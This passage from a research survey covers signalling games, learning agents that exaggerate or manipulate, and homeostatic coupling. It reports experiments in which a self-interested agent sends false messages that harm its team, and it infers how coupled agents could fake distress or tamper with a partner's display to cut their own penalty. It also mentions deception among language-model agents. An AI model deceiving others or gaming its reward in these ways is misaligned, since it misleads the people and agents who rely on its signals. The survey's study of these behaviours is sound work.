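The slope has to be positive, so $\rho$ must exceed $\omega$, which means every sender in this range exaggerates. The report is honest in state 0, and the exaggeration then grows towards $b/k$ without reaching it. The thermometer model gave the same kind of ratio, the gap of 2 between the targets divided by the penalty $c$. This is signal jamming again, because a receiver who expects inflation would read an honest 0.5 as a lower state.

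With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, a sender in state 0.5 reports about 0.6, and the receiver infers 0.5. The scale ends at 1, which limits how far senders in high states can exaggerate. Solving Kartik's equations gives a cut-off of about 0.86, below which the receiver learns the exact state. Every sender above the cut-off reports 1, and the receiver picks the middle of the range from the cut-off to 1. Kartik proved that some bunching of this kind remains on a bounded scale however large the penalty for lying, as long as the truth is the claim with the smallest penalty for the highest type.

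The penalty for lying reduces both sides' average losses here. The receiver's falls from 0.031 to about 0.0002, and the sender's falls from 0.041 to about 0.019, even though it now includes a penalty for every exaggeration. A penalty can also restore communication where messages without one would convey nothing. At $b = 0.3$, any $k$ above 0.05 lets the receiver learn something. If $k$ is very small, the equilibrium resembles the one without a penalty, except that every sender makes the highest literal claim and signals its interval by the choice of wording. Kartik's results concern one class of equilibria, in which low states separate and high states pool. The standard methods for ruling out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs have limited power in his model, but he shows that Bernheim and Severinov's modified version of one method leaves only this class.

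Gullible receivers have a similar effect. If a fraction $q$ of receivers believe whatever they hear, the sender behaves as though lying carried a penalty of intensity $k = q/(1-q)$, because a large exaggeration would push the believers' action past the sender's own target. This penalty is smallest when the sender claims $\omega + b$ instead of the truth. The sophisticated receivers benefit from the sender's restraint, but the gullible ones still take an action that is too high.

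### Two learners with no shared language

These equilibria assume that each party knows how the other behaves. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) asked whether simple reinforcement learners would reach the same equilibria without being told anything.

Condorelli and Furlan used six states from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, six messages and eleven possible actions. The sender kept a table with an estimated reward for each message in each state, and the receiver kept one for each action after each message. Both started with random estimates, so the messages meant nothing at first. In each round an agent usually picked the option with the highest estimate and sometimes tried others, less often as training went on. It then moved that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Neither agent remembered past rounds. They tested 101 biases between 0 and 0.5 and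 ran 1,000 simulations at each.

Every run in this main set-up converged, typically within a million rounds, and at most biases the agents ended almost exactly in equilibrium. The exceptions were near the bias where full honesty stops being an equilibrium and the bias where babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, an agent could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response, which is tiny compared with the receiver's loss of about 0.117 from babbling on this grid.

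The states are 0.2 apart, so a sender cannot misreport by less than that. Full honesty therefore remains an equilibrium up to $b = 0.1$, and some communication is possible up to 0.3, instead of 0.25 with a continuous state. Just above 0.1, the best equilibrium has one message for state 0, one for 0.2 and 0.4, and one for the top three states. By my calculation, those messages convey about 56% of the information about the state, measured by mutual information.

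When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the next best. Below 0.1 they did worse than they could have. They were fully honest only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they had moved to the three-message equilibrium, although full honesty was still available. More exploration during training brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

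Condorelli and Furlan also replaced the squared penalty with absolute distance and with the fourth power of distance, and got similar results. This is close to the missing test of the penalty's shape, but they compared the agents' rewards with the theoretical best for each penalty and did not report how informative the messages were. All three penalties have a target, and on a continuous scale all three give the same intervals, so theory predicts little difference between them.

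In one variation, low states were more common than high ones, and the outcome looked more like manipulation. The receiver did worse than under babbling, and the sender did better. The receiver could have secured its babbling payoff by ignoring the messages, so it had evidently not learned its best response. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the coarse grid sometimes left the receiver with several equally good actions.

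### Learners that never settle

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) kept a similar learner as the sender but changed the receiver to one that knows the sender's current policy and always responds optimally to it. They used 21 states and a little random experimentation throughout.

With no bias, the sender always learned to be informative, even when it started out babbling. It achieved at least 98% of the improvement over babbling that full honesty would bring, but never 100% in these runs, even when it started out fully honest. The shortfall comes from random experimentation. Any message might be an accident, so the receiver shades its action towards 0.5. The sender then gains by reporting a more extreme state than the true one, which makes the receiver shade its action further. A learner can therefore distort its signals even when both agents have the same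 target. When the randomness faded very slowly, the sender nearly always learned to be fully honest.

With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, learning never settled. Calvano and colleagues proved that none of the Crawford-Sobel equilibria is stable for this learner when the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. In the simulations, senders in the highest states shared messages, while those in lower states kept switching to the message of a higher state. The receiver reinterpreted each message as its use changed. Eventually senders stopped using the lowest message, the receiver came to treat it as uninformative, and senders near the middle began using it, which restarted the cycle.

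This constant inflation was more informative than the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium, and both parties did better. The receiver's speed probably matters a great deal, since it never acts on an outdated meaning. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who adapts more slowly than the sender would learn less, but they did not test this. Their result differs from Condorelli and Furlan's, whose agents stopped exploring and settled. The two experiments differ in the receiver, the grid and the exploration, so we can't tell which of these is responsible.

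Conflict has a similar effect in a task without target states. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), a sender advised a receiver that moved around collecting objects. The receiver preferred apples, and the researchers shifted the sender's preference step by step towards diamonds. The sender's advice served the receiver less often as their preferences moved apart. When the receiver could see little for itself, the sender typically recommended only what suited its own preference. A receiver with a wider view relied more on its own policy and collected more apples.

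Language models behave differently when they play the sender without any training on the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the state, the payoff rule and a bias from 0 to 0.12. The models typically reported the state plus the bias, rather than the true state or an interval containing it. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed their own payoff or honesty. At $b = 0.12$, messages from the seven models that gave usable answers conveyed about 82% of the information about the state, compared with 18% in the best equilibrium.

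The receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages afterwards. It subtracted the constant bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A receiver who took the same numbers at face value would have chosen the sender's target almost every time. The models had no chance to learn from a receiver's responses, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept inflating their reports once a receiver began correcting for it.

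## Homeostatic agents that read each other's distress

So far, receivers have responded to a signal only because it helped them reach their own targets. A designer can also make the sender's state part of the receiver's penalty, which researchers call coupling. An agent whose penalty rises when its partner goes hungry has a reason to feed that partner. But if looking hungry brings food, the partner may gain by looking hungrier than it is. The feeding agent might also find it easier to make its partner look less hungry than to feed it.

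### Observing hunger and sharing it

Capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food that only one of them can reach. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man modelled this behaviour in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using three environments of increasing difficulty.

In the simplest setup, each of two agents has an energy level that is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1 at each step and stays there until the agent eats. One agent, the possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the partner, which has no actions. The episode ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row.

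The possessor's deviation from its target, its drive, is $D = -\ln P^*(s)$, where $P^*$ is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. That makes the drive about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next, as in Yoshida's single-agent model. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- *None*: the possessor neither observes the partner's energy nor is rewarded for it.
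- *Cognitive*: the possessor observes the partner's energy, but its reward stays the same.
- *Affective*: the possessor doesn't observe the partner's energy, but its drive becomes $D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$.
- *Full*: the possessor has both the observation and the coupled drive.

Each condition had 20 trained possessors. Without coupling, possessors rarely passed food and episodes stayed short, whether or not they could see the partner's energy. With coupling, both agents survived for long stretches. Possessors in the affective condition couldn't tell when the partner was hungry, so they passed food very often and gave more than the partner needed. Possessors in the full condition were more selective, and passed food more often than the affective group when the partner was Low.

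Observation alone fails because the rewards give the possessor no reason to act on its partner's hunger. A possessor that always eats stays High, while passing always risks a drop to Low. The partner's starvation ends the episode, but a possessor that stays High would have earned zero at every remaining step, so it loses nothing.

The second environment is a row of five positions with the partner stuck at the left end and food at the right. The possessor can walk, pick up food, eat it, or carry it to the partner. Energy is now a continuous number with a target of 0. Each step uses 0.003 and a meal adds 0.1, so each agent needs a meal about every 33 steps. A round trip to feed the partner takes about 10 steps, which leaves the possessor plenty of time to feed both.

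The drive here is the squared deviation, so a meal lowers the drive of an agent that is $x$ below its target by $0.2x - 0.01$. The partner's deviation counts for half. Ignoring the walk, passing a meal therefore beats eating it when the partner's shortfall $y$ satisfies

$$y > 2x - 0.05$$

so the partner has to be roughly twice as hungry as the possessor. Again only coupled possessors learned to help.

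In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field, and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. At each step, an agent also has a 0.0005 probability of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and immobilises it. A selfish agent can therefore benefit from keeping its partner alive, since it may need rescuing later. Even so, helping appeared only with coupling. This may be because the discount factor of 0.99 puts most of the weight on the next hundred steps, in which an agent has only about a 5% chance of an accident.

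*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the study, lists a meal in this field as worth 0.3 rather than 0.1 but reports the same pattern.

### Learning to read a display

In these experiments the simulation gave the possessor the partner's true energy. Yoshida and Man then replaced that value with an outward display that stands in for facial expression. A small neural network turns each agent's energy into five numbers that the other agent can see. Its weights are random, fixed and identical in both agents, so equal energy always produces the same display.

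The possessor knows its own energy and its own display, so it can learn what a display means by studying itself. It trains a second network, the decoder, to recover its energy $s_n$ from its display $v_n$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\text{dec}(v_n) - s_n\right)^2$$

It then applies the same decoder to the partner's display. With coupling, the square of the decoded energy replaces the partner's true drive, again with a weight of 0.5.

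The table gives the average number of steps the pair survived in the five-position environment, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

| What the possessor receives | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the display, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, and sees the display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
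| Coupling, and sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at its target and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the figures without coupling are consistent with nobody feeding it. Training the decoder clearly helped possessors that had both coupling and an observation, but with coupling alone the intervals overlap.

Coupled possessors kept their partners alive for over 1,000 steps even with a decoder that had learned nothing. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and suspect it is related to energy being continuous here, because it didn't happen in the High-or-Low environment. One possible reason is that even a random decoder's output changes with the partner's energy. If feeding the partner happens to bring that output closer to zero, the possessor is rewarded for feeding. Training could then reinforce feeding even if the output doesn't accurately represent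 the partner's hunger.

### A smaller model with parts that can be switched off

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with agents that don't learn, in a program small enough to trace by hand. The actor simulates possible sequences of actions and chooses the one it predicts will lead to the best internal state for itself.

Energy runs from 0 to 1, and distress is the shortfall below a set point. The actor's coupled distress is

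$$d = d_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, d_{\text{partner}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. This number feeds into the variables that score the actor's plans, and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare.

In the first task, the actor has one item of food and can eat it, pass it to a passive partner or do nothing. The actor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the actor switches from eating to passing when $\lambda$ reaches about 0.91. The switch may come this close to 1, where both agents' distress counts equally, because the food adds the same 0.25 to the energy of whichever agent gets it. Sanyal ran the coupled version at $\lambda = 0.95$. The actor finished with an energy of 0.54 and the partner with 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 when the actor ate the food.

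The second task is a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in the middle. An uncoupled actor fetched the food, ate it, then idled, even when it had access to the partner's energy. A coupled actor carried the food across the corridor and gave it to the partner at step 9 of 18. The partner's final energy was 0.27 instead of 0.02, while the actor's fell from 0.745 to 0.605. Sanyal counts this as a rescue because the partner's energy rose above its starting value, although it didn't return to its set point. The program is deterministic, and 64 runs with different random seeds gave identical results.

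Sanyal then disabled parts of the coupled program, calling these changes lesions. Helping continued after a sham lesion, which left the coupling intact. It disappeared in both tasks when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The incorrect-value result shows that helping depended on an accurate signal, not just on an extra number in the calculation.

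When the corridor's metabolic load was low, the actor passed food to its distressed partner at every tested coupling from 0.25 to 1, but at medium and high load it never did, even at a coupling of 1. Raising the load increased energy use and also changed the value of food, so the test can't separate the two effects.

Sanyal qualifies the result for observation alone. With $\lambda = 0$, the partner's energy cannot affect the actor's score in this program, so the actor was bound to ignore it. Observation might still support helping in a richer system, such as one where a partner returns favours within a short enough period.

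### Neither study observed distortion

Neither study could have shown an agent distorting a signal. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the display is a fixed function of energy, and no agent can alter its own display or its partner's. In Sanyal's, the partner is passive and has no display, and the actor works from an estimate of the partner's energy. The incorrect values in the lesion test came from the experimenter, not from any agent's policy, so they don't count as distortion. Everything in the next two subsections is inferred from the reward functions.

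### How a sender could exaggerate

If both agents in the five-position environment are 0.2 below their targets, then by the rule above the possessor passes a meal only if the partner appears to be at least 0.35 below. A partner that could display that value would get the meal with a distortion of 0.15. The meal would reduce its true squared deviation from 0.04 to 0.01, which is worth 3 points at the study's reward scale of 100.

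As before, the risk of overshooting limits the exaggeration. Here a partner only 0.05 below target gains nothing from a meal, and if it is any closer to target, a meal increases its penalty.

The shape of the receiver's penalty also matters. Under the squared drive, a partner that looks hungrier also seems to benefit more from each meal. Sanyal's distress measure is a plain shortfall, so overstating it by a fixed amount adds the same amount before and after the meal. Apart from the effects of limits and feedback in the program, that shouldn't make passing food more attractive unless the partner is close to its set point.

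The sender can also exploit the timing of its display. Suppose it looks 0.5 below target until it gets a meal, then shows its true shortfall of 0.1. The decoded drive falls sharply, and the possessor earns 12 points for passing instead of 1.5. The possessor lost 10.5 points when the display first worsened, so its total is no higher than with an honest display. But if that loss comes whatever the possessor does, only the gain depends on passing, and training will favour passing.

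The possessor also cannot easily correct for any of this. In the thermometer model, B's penalty depended on the true temperature, so B could learn that the reading was too low. Here the penalty depends on the decoded display, so a possessor that discounted its partner's distress would still be penalised for it. The decoder trains only on the possessor's own displays, which are honest. If both agents shared one policy and both exaggerated, the decoder would train on exaggerated displays and could learn to subtract the excess, as in signal jamming.

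If the coupling runs both ways, the sender has less reason to exaggerate. Suppose the sender also gives half weight to the possessor's drive, and the possessor is 0.2 below target. The sender wants the meal only if its shortfall exceeds 0.125, while the possessor gives it up only if the sender's shortfall exceeds 0.35. When the shortfall is between those values, the sender gains from exaggerating it. Below 0.125, the sender would rather the possessor ate, so it could gain by hiding its hunger from a possessor that passes food too readily. If each agent gave the other's drive full weight, the two thresholds would be the same and neither agent would have a reason to mislead the other about this choice.

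To test these predictions, an experimenter would have to add two things:

- an action that changes the sender's display without changing its energy, for example by adding to the five displayed numbers;
- a learning policy for the sender, rewarded according to its true energy, since the partner in the two decoder environments has no policy.

Begging by young birds is a natural comparison. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* notes that biologists widely regard begging as an honest sign of need, even though selection favours chicks that demand more food than their parents are willing to give. In one influential model, a cost of begging keeps the signal honest. *One problem, too many solutions* recounts that Nöldeke and Samuelson showed this cost is proportional to what the parent loses by giving food, and that relatedness alone sets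 the proportion. Relatedness plays much the same role in this model as the coupling weight does for the agents.

A coupled agent can be exploited without any false display, even when it predicts its partner's behavior accurately. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One agent gave its partner's payoff a fixed weight of 0.6 and its own a weight of 0.4. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, and it earned 0 points a round while the partner earned 5.

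### How a receiver could alter the display

A coupled possessor might also tamper with what it reads (the reading route). The decoder experiments already meet one condition for this, because they compute the possessor's penalty from the partner's display.

Suppose the partner is 0.6 below target, which adds 18 points to the possessor's penalty. Carrying a meal to the partner takes several steps and removes 5.5 points. Making the display look like that of a partner at its target removes all 18 at once, but the partner would then starve in about 130 steps unless the possessor fed it for some other reason.

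The environment would have to allow:

- an action that changes the partner's display but not its energy, such as covering it or overwriting the five numbers;
- an effect that lasts for many steps, or an action cheap enough to repeat.

It would also have to let the possessor tamper without giving up much food or time, because otherwise feeding could remain the better choice. When the coupling uses the partner's true energy, as in Yoshida and Man's first experiments, the possessor gains nothing by altering the display.

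A limited field of view could cause the same problem without any new action. If the possessor could see the display only from nearby, and the designer set the partner's contribution to zero whenever the display was out of sight, walking away would lower the penalty as much as covering the display. In the published experiments, the possessor can see the display from everywhere.

### Experiments that come closer

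In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) let a learning agent control its own signal of need, though their agents are not homeostatic. They used the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a donor holds water that a beneficiary may need. The beneficiary can stay silent, signal weakly or signal strongly, and stronger signals reduce its payoff more. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus $r$ times the other's, which is the same form as the coupled drive.

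They ran 1,000 simulations of 500 rounds for each set of parameter values. At $r = 0.5$, with a large loss to the donor from giving, the beneficiary learned to stay silent in 83.3% of runs and the donor learned to keep the water in 97.1%. At $r = 0.8$, with a small loss, the donor learned to give in 94.6%. The beneficiary settled on silence in only 46.1% of those runs, even though signalling could only leave it worse off. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute this to the small difference between the learned values of silence and a weak signal.

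These results show that an agent has little reason to beg when its partner gives anyway, as the possessors that oversupplied their partners did. They don't show whether agents exaggerate, because the beneficiary in the reported runs was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so the donor never had to infer a changing need.

Other systems have some of the missing parts. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) predates both homeostatic studies of displays and lesions. Its robot has set points for thirst, hunger and curiosity, and chooses by trial and error which sound to make for each need. A fixed rule makes it express whichever need is furthest from its set point, so it can't feign a different one. The survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes a negotiation program that uses reinforcement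 learning and generates deceptive emotions with the Weber-Fechner law, a formula relating the strength of a stimulus to how strongly people perceive it. The use of this formula suggests that the program's designers built the deception in.

Yoshida says on his personal website, *Verum factum*, that he is now studying how communication emerges in artificial agents "from the desire to survive". If those agents can choose their own signals, the work could directly test whether hungry agents learn to exaggerate.

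## Robots that influence partners through behaviour and messages

Two earlier experiments gave an agent more influence over its partners than the homeostatic agents had. In a 2021 experiment, a robot tried to stay close to a partner it couldn't see, and its movements affected where the partner went next. In a 2020 experiment, a self-interested agent sent messages to a team that had learned to rely on them.

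### A partner that reacts to where the robot stops

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, simulated a robot that moves around a plane while its partner sits at one of three places on a circle. The robot's reward at each step is

$$r = -\lVert s - z \rVert$$

where $s$ is the robot's position and $z$ the partner's. This is an absolute-distance penalty, and the partner's location sets the target state.

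An interaction lasts 50 steps, and then another begins. If the robot ends an interaction inside the circle, the partner jumps counterclockwise to the next place; otherwise, the partner stays where it is. The partner follows this rule mechanically and has no reward of its own.

A robot that knows all this should find the partner and stop beside it, just outside the circle. That adds almost nothing to its penalty, and the partner will be in the same place next time. If the robot doesn't know where the partner is, and the three places are evenly spaced and equally likely, its best guess is the centre, which is one radius from each of them. Picking one of the places at random would put it about 1.15 radii from the partner on average. But the centre is inside the circle, so a robot that waits there makes the partner move every time.

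### How the robot infers the partner's strategy

Wang and colleagues use "strategy" to mean whatever governs the partner's behaviour during an interaction. In the circle task, the strategy is the partner's location. The robot infers the strategy with two neural networks. The encoder takes the states, actions and rewards from the last interaction and produces a short code that represents the partner's predicted next strategy. The decoder uses this code and the robot's current state and action to predict the robot's next state and reward. The two networks are trained together to make these predictions accurate.

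The networks don't receive the partner's position as input, but the rewards contain that information. Each reward is a distance, and distances from three points not in a line are enough to locate a fourth point in a plane. The robot's final position then determines whether the partner will move. An encoder that has learned the partner's rule can therefore predict where the partner will be next.

The method comes from Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, who trained the robot to maximise its task reward over many interactions and gave it no extra reward for influencing anyone. Wang and colleagues added a stability reward:

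$$R = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,R_{\text{stable}}, \qquad R_{\text{stable}} = -d(z^j, z^{j-1})$$

Here $z^j$ is the predicted strategy for interaction $j$, and $d$ measures how far it is from the previous prediction. In most tasks the predictions are categories, so the stability reward is 0 when the prediction stays the same and −1 when it changes. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in the main experiments.

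The stability reward makes learning easier because a robot that holds its partner in place needs to learn only one response, rather than the partner's rule and a good response to each strategy. In the three-place circle, robots learned to hold the partner still only when the weight $\beta$ was at least 0.4. Their task reward was highest between 0.4 and 0.8, and with larger weights they neglected the task. The distance penalty made influencing the partner worthwhile, but these robots also needed the stability reward to learn to do it.

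The stability reward penalises distance, and it depends on the robot's predictions rather than the partner's actual moves. In principle, the robot could therefore earn the reward by changing how it reads the partner, without making the partner more stable. An encoder that always produced the same code would earn the full reward. Training the decoder discourages this, because a constant code gives poor predictions whenever the partner moves.

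### Driving, reaching and listening

Wang and colleagues compared their method with five others. The first was an ordinary reinforcement learner with no model of the partner. The second, Xie and colleagues' LILI, models the partner but has no stability reward. The third rewarded familiar states, and the fourth used only the stability reward. The fifth, the oracle, had direct access to the partner's strategy.

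| Task | Task reward | What keeps the partner's strategy fixed | Result with the stability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, three places | Minus distance to the partner | Ending outside the circle | Level with the oracle |
| Driving | −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | Passing on the left early enough | The only method to avoid every collision |
| Robot arm reaching | Minus distance to the partner's chosen goal | Ending with the arm above a set height | Level with the oracle |
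| Speaker and listener | Minus distance | Going near the speaker | Better than every other method, including the oracle |

The results are learning curves rather than final scores. The method also beat the other methods, except the oracle, on a circle with eight places. In another version, the robot started close to two places where it couldn't hold the partner, and a third, stable place was further away. The competing methods chased the partner around the nearby places, while robots with the stability reward headed for the distant one.

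In the driving task, the robot is a fast car that has to pass a slow one on a three-lane road with a hazard in the middle lane. If the robot moves into the left lane early enough, the slow car merges right in the next interaction. Otherwise, the slow car cuts into whichever lane the robot used last time. The robot can therefore avoid collisions by consistently passing on the left.

The speaker-and-listener task reverses the usual roles, so the robot receives the signal. It has to reach one of three goals, and only the speaker knows which. The speaker sends a message, but the code linking messages to goals keeps changing unless the robot goes near the speaker. Robots with the stability reward learned to make this detour after about 250 interactions and then learned what the messages meant. Robots using LILI discovered the detour at around interaction 1,250, but their task reward fell while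 they were making it, and they stopped. With most of the other methods, the robot ended up waiting at the average position of the goals.

### Influence without a false signal

None of these tasks clearly shows the robot distorting a signal. In the circle task, the partner reacts to whether the robot actually stopped inside or outside the circle. The partner infers nothing else from this, so there is no state for the signal to misrepresent. In the driving task, one could read an early move to the left as a sign that the car is fast, but then the signal is accurate. In the speaker-and-listener task, the robot's influence makes the speaker's signal more informative.

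By the standard used so far, the robot influences its partner without manipulating it, because it chooses its behaviour for the effect on the partner but neither distorts nor withholds a signal. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) use the words differently in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. They count a robot's policy as influential if it earns more reward than the robot's original policy and the human behaves differently in response, and they also describe this as manipulating the human's behaviour. Their definition doesn't depend on whether the human believes anything false.

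The distinction would matter if the partner had to infer something hidden. For example, the slow driver might guess which lane the fast car will take from its early steering, and the fast car might learn to drift left before passing on the right. That would be distortion, and the same collision penalty could encourage it. The partners in Wang and colleagues' experiments make no such guesses, so the experiments can't show whether a robot would learn to exploit them.

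People are harder to influence than scripted partners. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, tested Wang and colleagues' stability method with a robot arm that pushed four coloured blocks towards a person, who stacked them into a tower. The robot had a target tower, which it never revealed to the participants. Its reward was zero if every block was in the right position and fell to −800 if none was, so this too was a deviation penalty. With the stability method, the robot often left the blocks at similar distances, people stacked them roughly at random, and the reward fluctuated.

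Parekh and colleagues' own method trains with several kinds of partner and learns to tell them apart. In their experiment, the researchers told the 18 participants in what order to build. The robot spaced the blocks out, which encouraged people to take the nearest one first, and within 35 towers it was getting its target tower. The blocks were where they appeared to be, so the robot again influenced people without giving them false information, although they didn't know what it was steering them towards.

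Influence can also wear off. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in person share a simulated road 36 times with a car that was penalised for the human driver's speed and for collisions. The car used a game-theoretic planner rather than Wang and colleagues' method, but both treat the partner's way of reacting as fixed. People often yielded at first, but by the end they had learned to ignore or avoid the car. The roundabout was an exception online, because people rarely yielded there to begin with.

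One response is to make the robot less predictable. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that robots kept their influence for longer when their actions were deliberately harder to anticipate. This is closer to concealment, because the driver learns less about the robot's next action from its behaviour.

### A self-interested agent on a team's channel

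In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) gave their agents a dedicated communication channel. Each agent sees only the part of a grid around it. A neural network turns this view into a list of numbers, which is the agent's message. No one assigns meanings to the numbers in advance. Agents within range exchange messages, and a graph neural network, a type of network suited to data on connected points, combines them and passes them on over several steps. Another network then uses the result to choose the agent's move.

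The training had three stages:

1. The whole team trained together to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, and learned to send useful messages.
2. Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one agent with a self-interested agent, which trained to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed.
3. The rest of the team resumed training in the presence of the self-interested agent.

The second stage used an unusual learning rule. The update to the self-interested agent's weights $\theta_n$ follows

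$$g_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_n} \log \pi_j(a_j \mid z)\, A_n(s)\Big]$$

where $\pi_j(a_j \mid z)$ is the probability that agent $j$ takes action $a_j$ given the agents' observations $z$, and $A_n(s)$ is how much better things went for the self-interested agent than expected. The sum includes the actions of the whole team. If a teammate does something that benefits the self-interested agent, training adjusts that agent's messages to make the teammate more likely to do it again.

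Training can do this because the channel is differentiable, which lets training trace a change in a teammate's action back through the teammate's network to the message that caused it. In effect, training computes the factor $da/dy$ from the receiver-route formula, which most senders would have to discover by trial and error. The results therefore show what a sender can learn when it has access to its receivers' networks. Without this access, it might learn much more slowly or not at all.

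### What the agent gained and the team lost

Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles, and an agent earns one point for entering a cell that no agent has visited. Split coverage is similar, but only cells in the right half earn points. In path planning, 16 agents move around a smaller grid laid out like a warehouse. Each agent earns one point for every step it spends at its own goal, and only one agent can occupy a cell at a time.

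The table gives the average reward per agent over 100 episodes.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Self-interested agent, can't send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Rest of the team | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Self-interested agent, can send messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Rest of the team | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Self-interested agent, after the team trains further | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
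| Rest of the team | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's reward by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. The other agents' average reward fell by 22%, 27% and 68% respectively.

In the coverage tasks, the self-interested agent's messages mostly moved points from the team to itself, because each cell gives points only once. In split coverage, it gained about 63 points and its five teammates together lost about 64. In ordinary coverage, it gained 58 and they lost 65. The harm was different in path planning, where the sender gained about 20 points and its 15 teammates together lost about 287. The agents in that task had separate goals and competed for room to move, not for the same points. Misled agents probably got in each other's way as well as out of the sender's.

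### Reading the messages

The messages are lists of numbers, so it is not obvious whether they are true or false. To find out what they meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, the interpreter, to reconstruct the cooperative agents' observations from their messages. In the coverage tasks it produced a map of the cells an agent had visited, and in path planning it produced the agent's goal. They then applied the interpreter to the self-interested agent's messages and compared the reconstructions with what that agent had observed.

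They scored the match by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. In their main examples, the cooperative agents scored 0.82 in coverage, compared with 0.29 for the self-interested agent. The scores were 0.66 and 0.11 in split coverage, and 1.00 and 0.32 in path planning. The reconstructed maps showed the self-interested agent reporting coverage that didn't match where it had been, and in path planning it indicated the wrong goal.

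A low score could mean only that the self-interested agent had adopted a different code. Even then, its receivers would have interpreted its messages in the original code, because their networks hadn't changed since they learned it. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter on the combined information inside each receiver, to recover that receiver's estimate of what the whole group had covered. The self-interested agent's messages evidently made these estimates worse. In one example from the coverage task, the score fell from 0.84 without the messages to 0.38 with them, and in split coverage it fell from 0.93 to 0.42.

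Two further tests connect the false messages to the rewards. In one, Blumenkamp and Prorok confined the self-interested agent to the left half of the grid and the team to the right, but kept the communication channel open. With no cells to compete for, the agent's messages did not affect anyone's reward. In the other, the agent shared the right half with the team, and its messages affected rewards again, as the receiver route predicts. The messages in the walled grid may still have been false, though, because accuracy did not raise the sender's reward either.

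The other test checked whether the team did worse simply because the self-interested agent took cells it would have taken even without sending false messages. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, reran the coverage task with a smaller team and made the self-interested agent send correct messages. The team then did about as well as when that agent sent nothing. They concluded that most of the damage came from the false messages rather than the agent's presence.

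Together, these results meet the standard for manipulation because the agent's policy reliably distorted a signal, the receivers acted on it, and their response raised the agent's reward. The agent's objective left out the other agents' rewards, but nobody trained it to harm the team or to lie.

### When the team trains further

In the third stage the team recovered most of what it had lost. It returned to within about 2 points of its original average in split coverage and path planning, and within about 6 in ordinary coverage. The self-interested agent earned less than it had when it couldn't send messages. In path planning its average fell to 5.6, compared with 17.8 without messages.

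This resembles signal jamming, but the self-interested agent had no chance to respond, so the result isn't an equilibrium. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) suggests this could change the outcome, because a filter for malicious messages can quickly lose its effect if the senders know about it and adapt.

Later work has studied the problem in language models. *When Agents Collude* (2026) found that deception persisted when three language-model agents communicated through a shared discussion channel.

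### Comparing the two experiments

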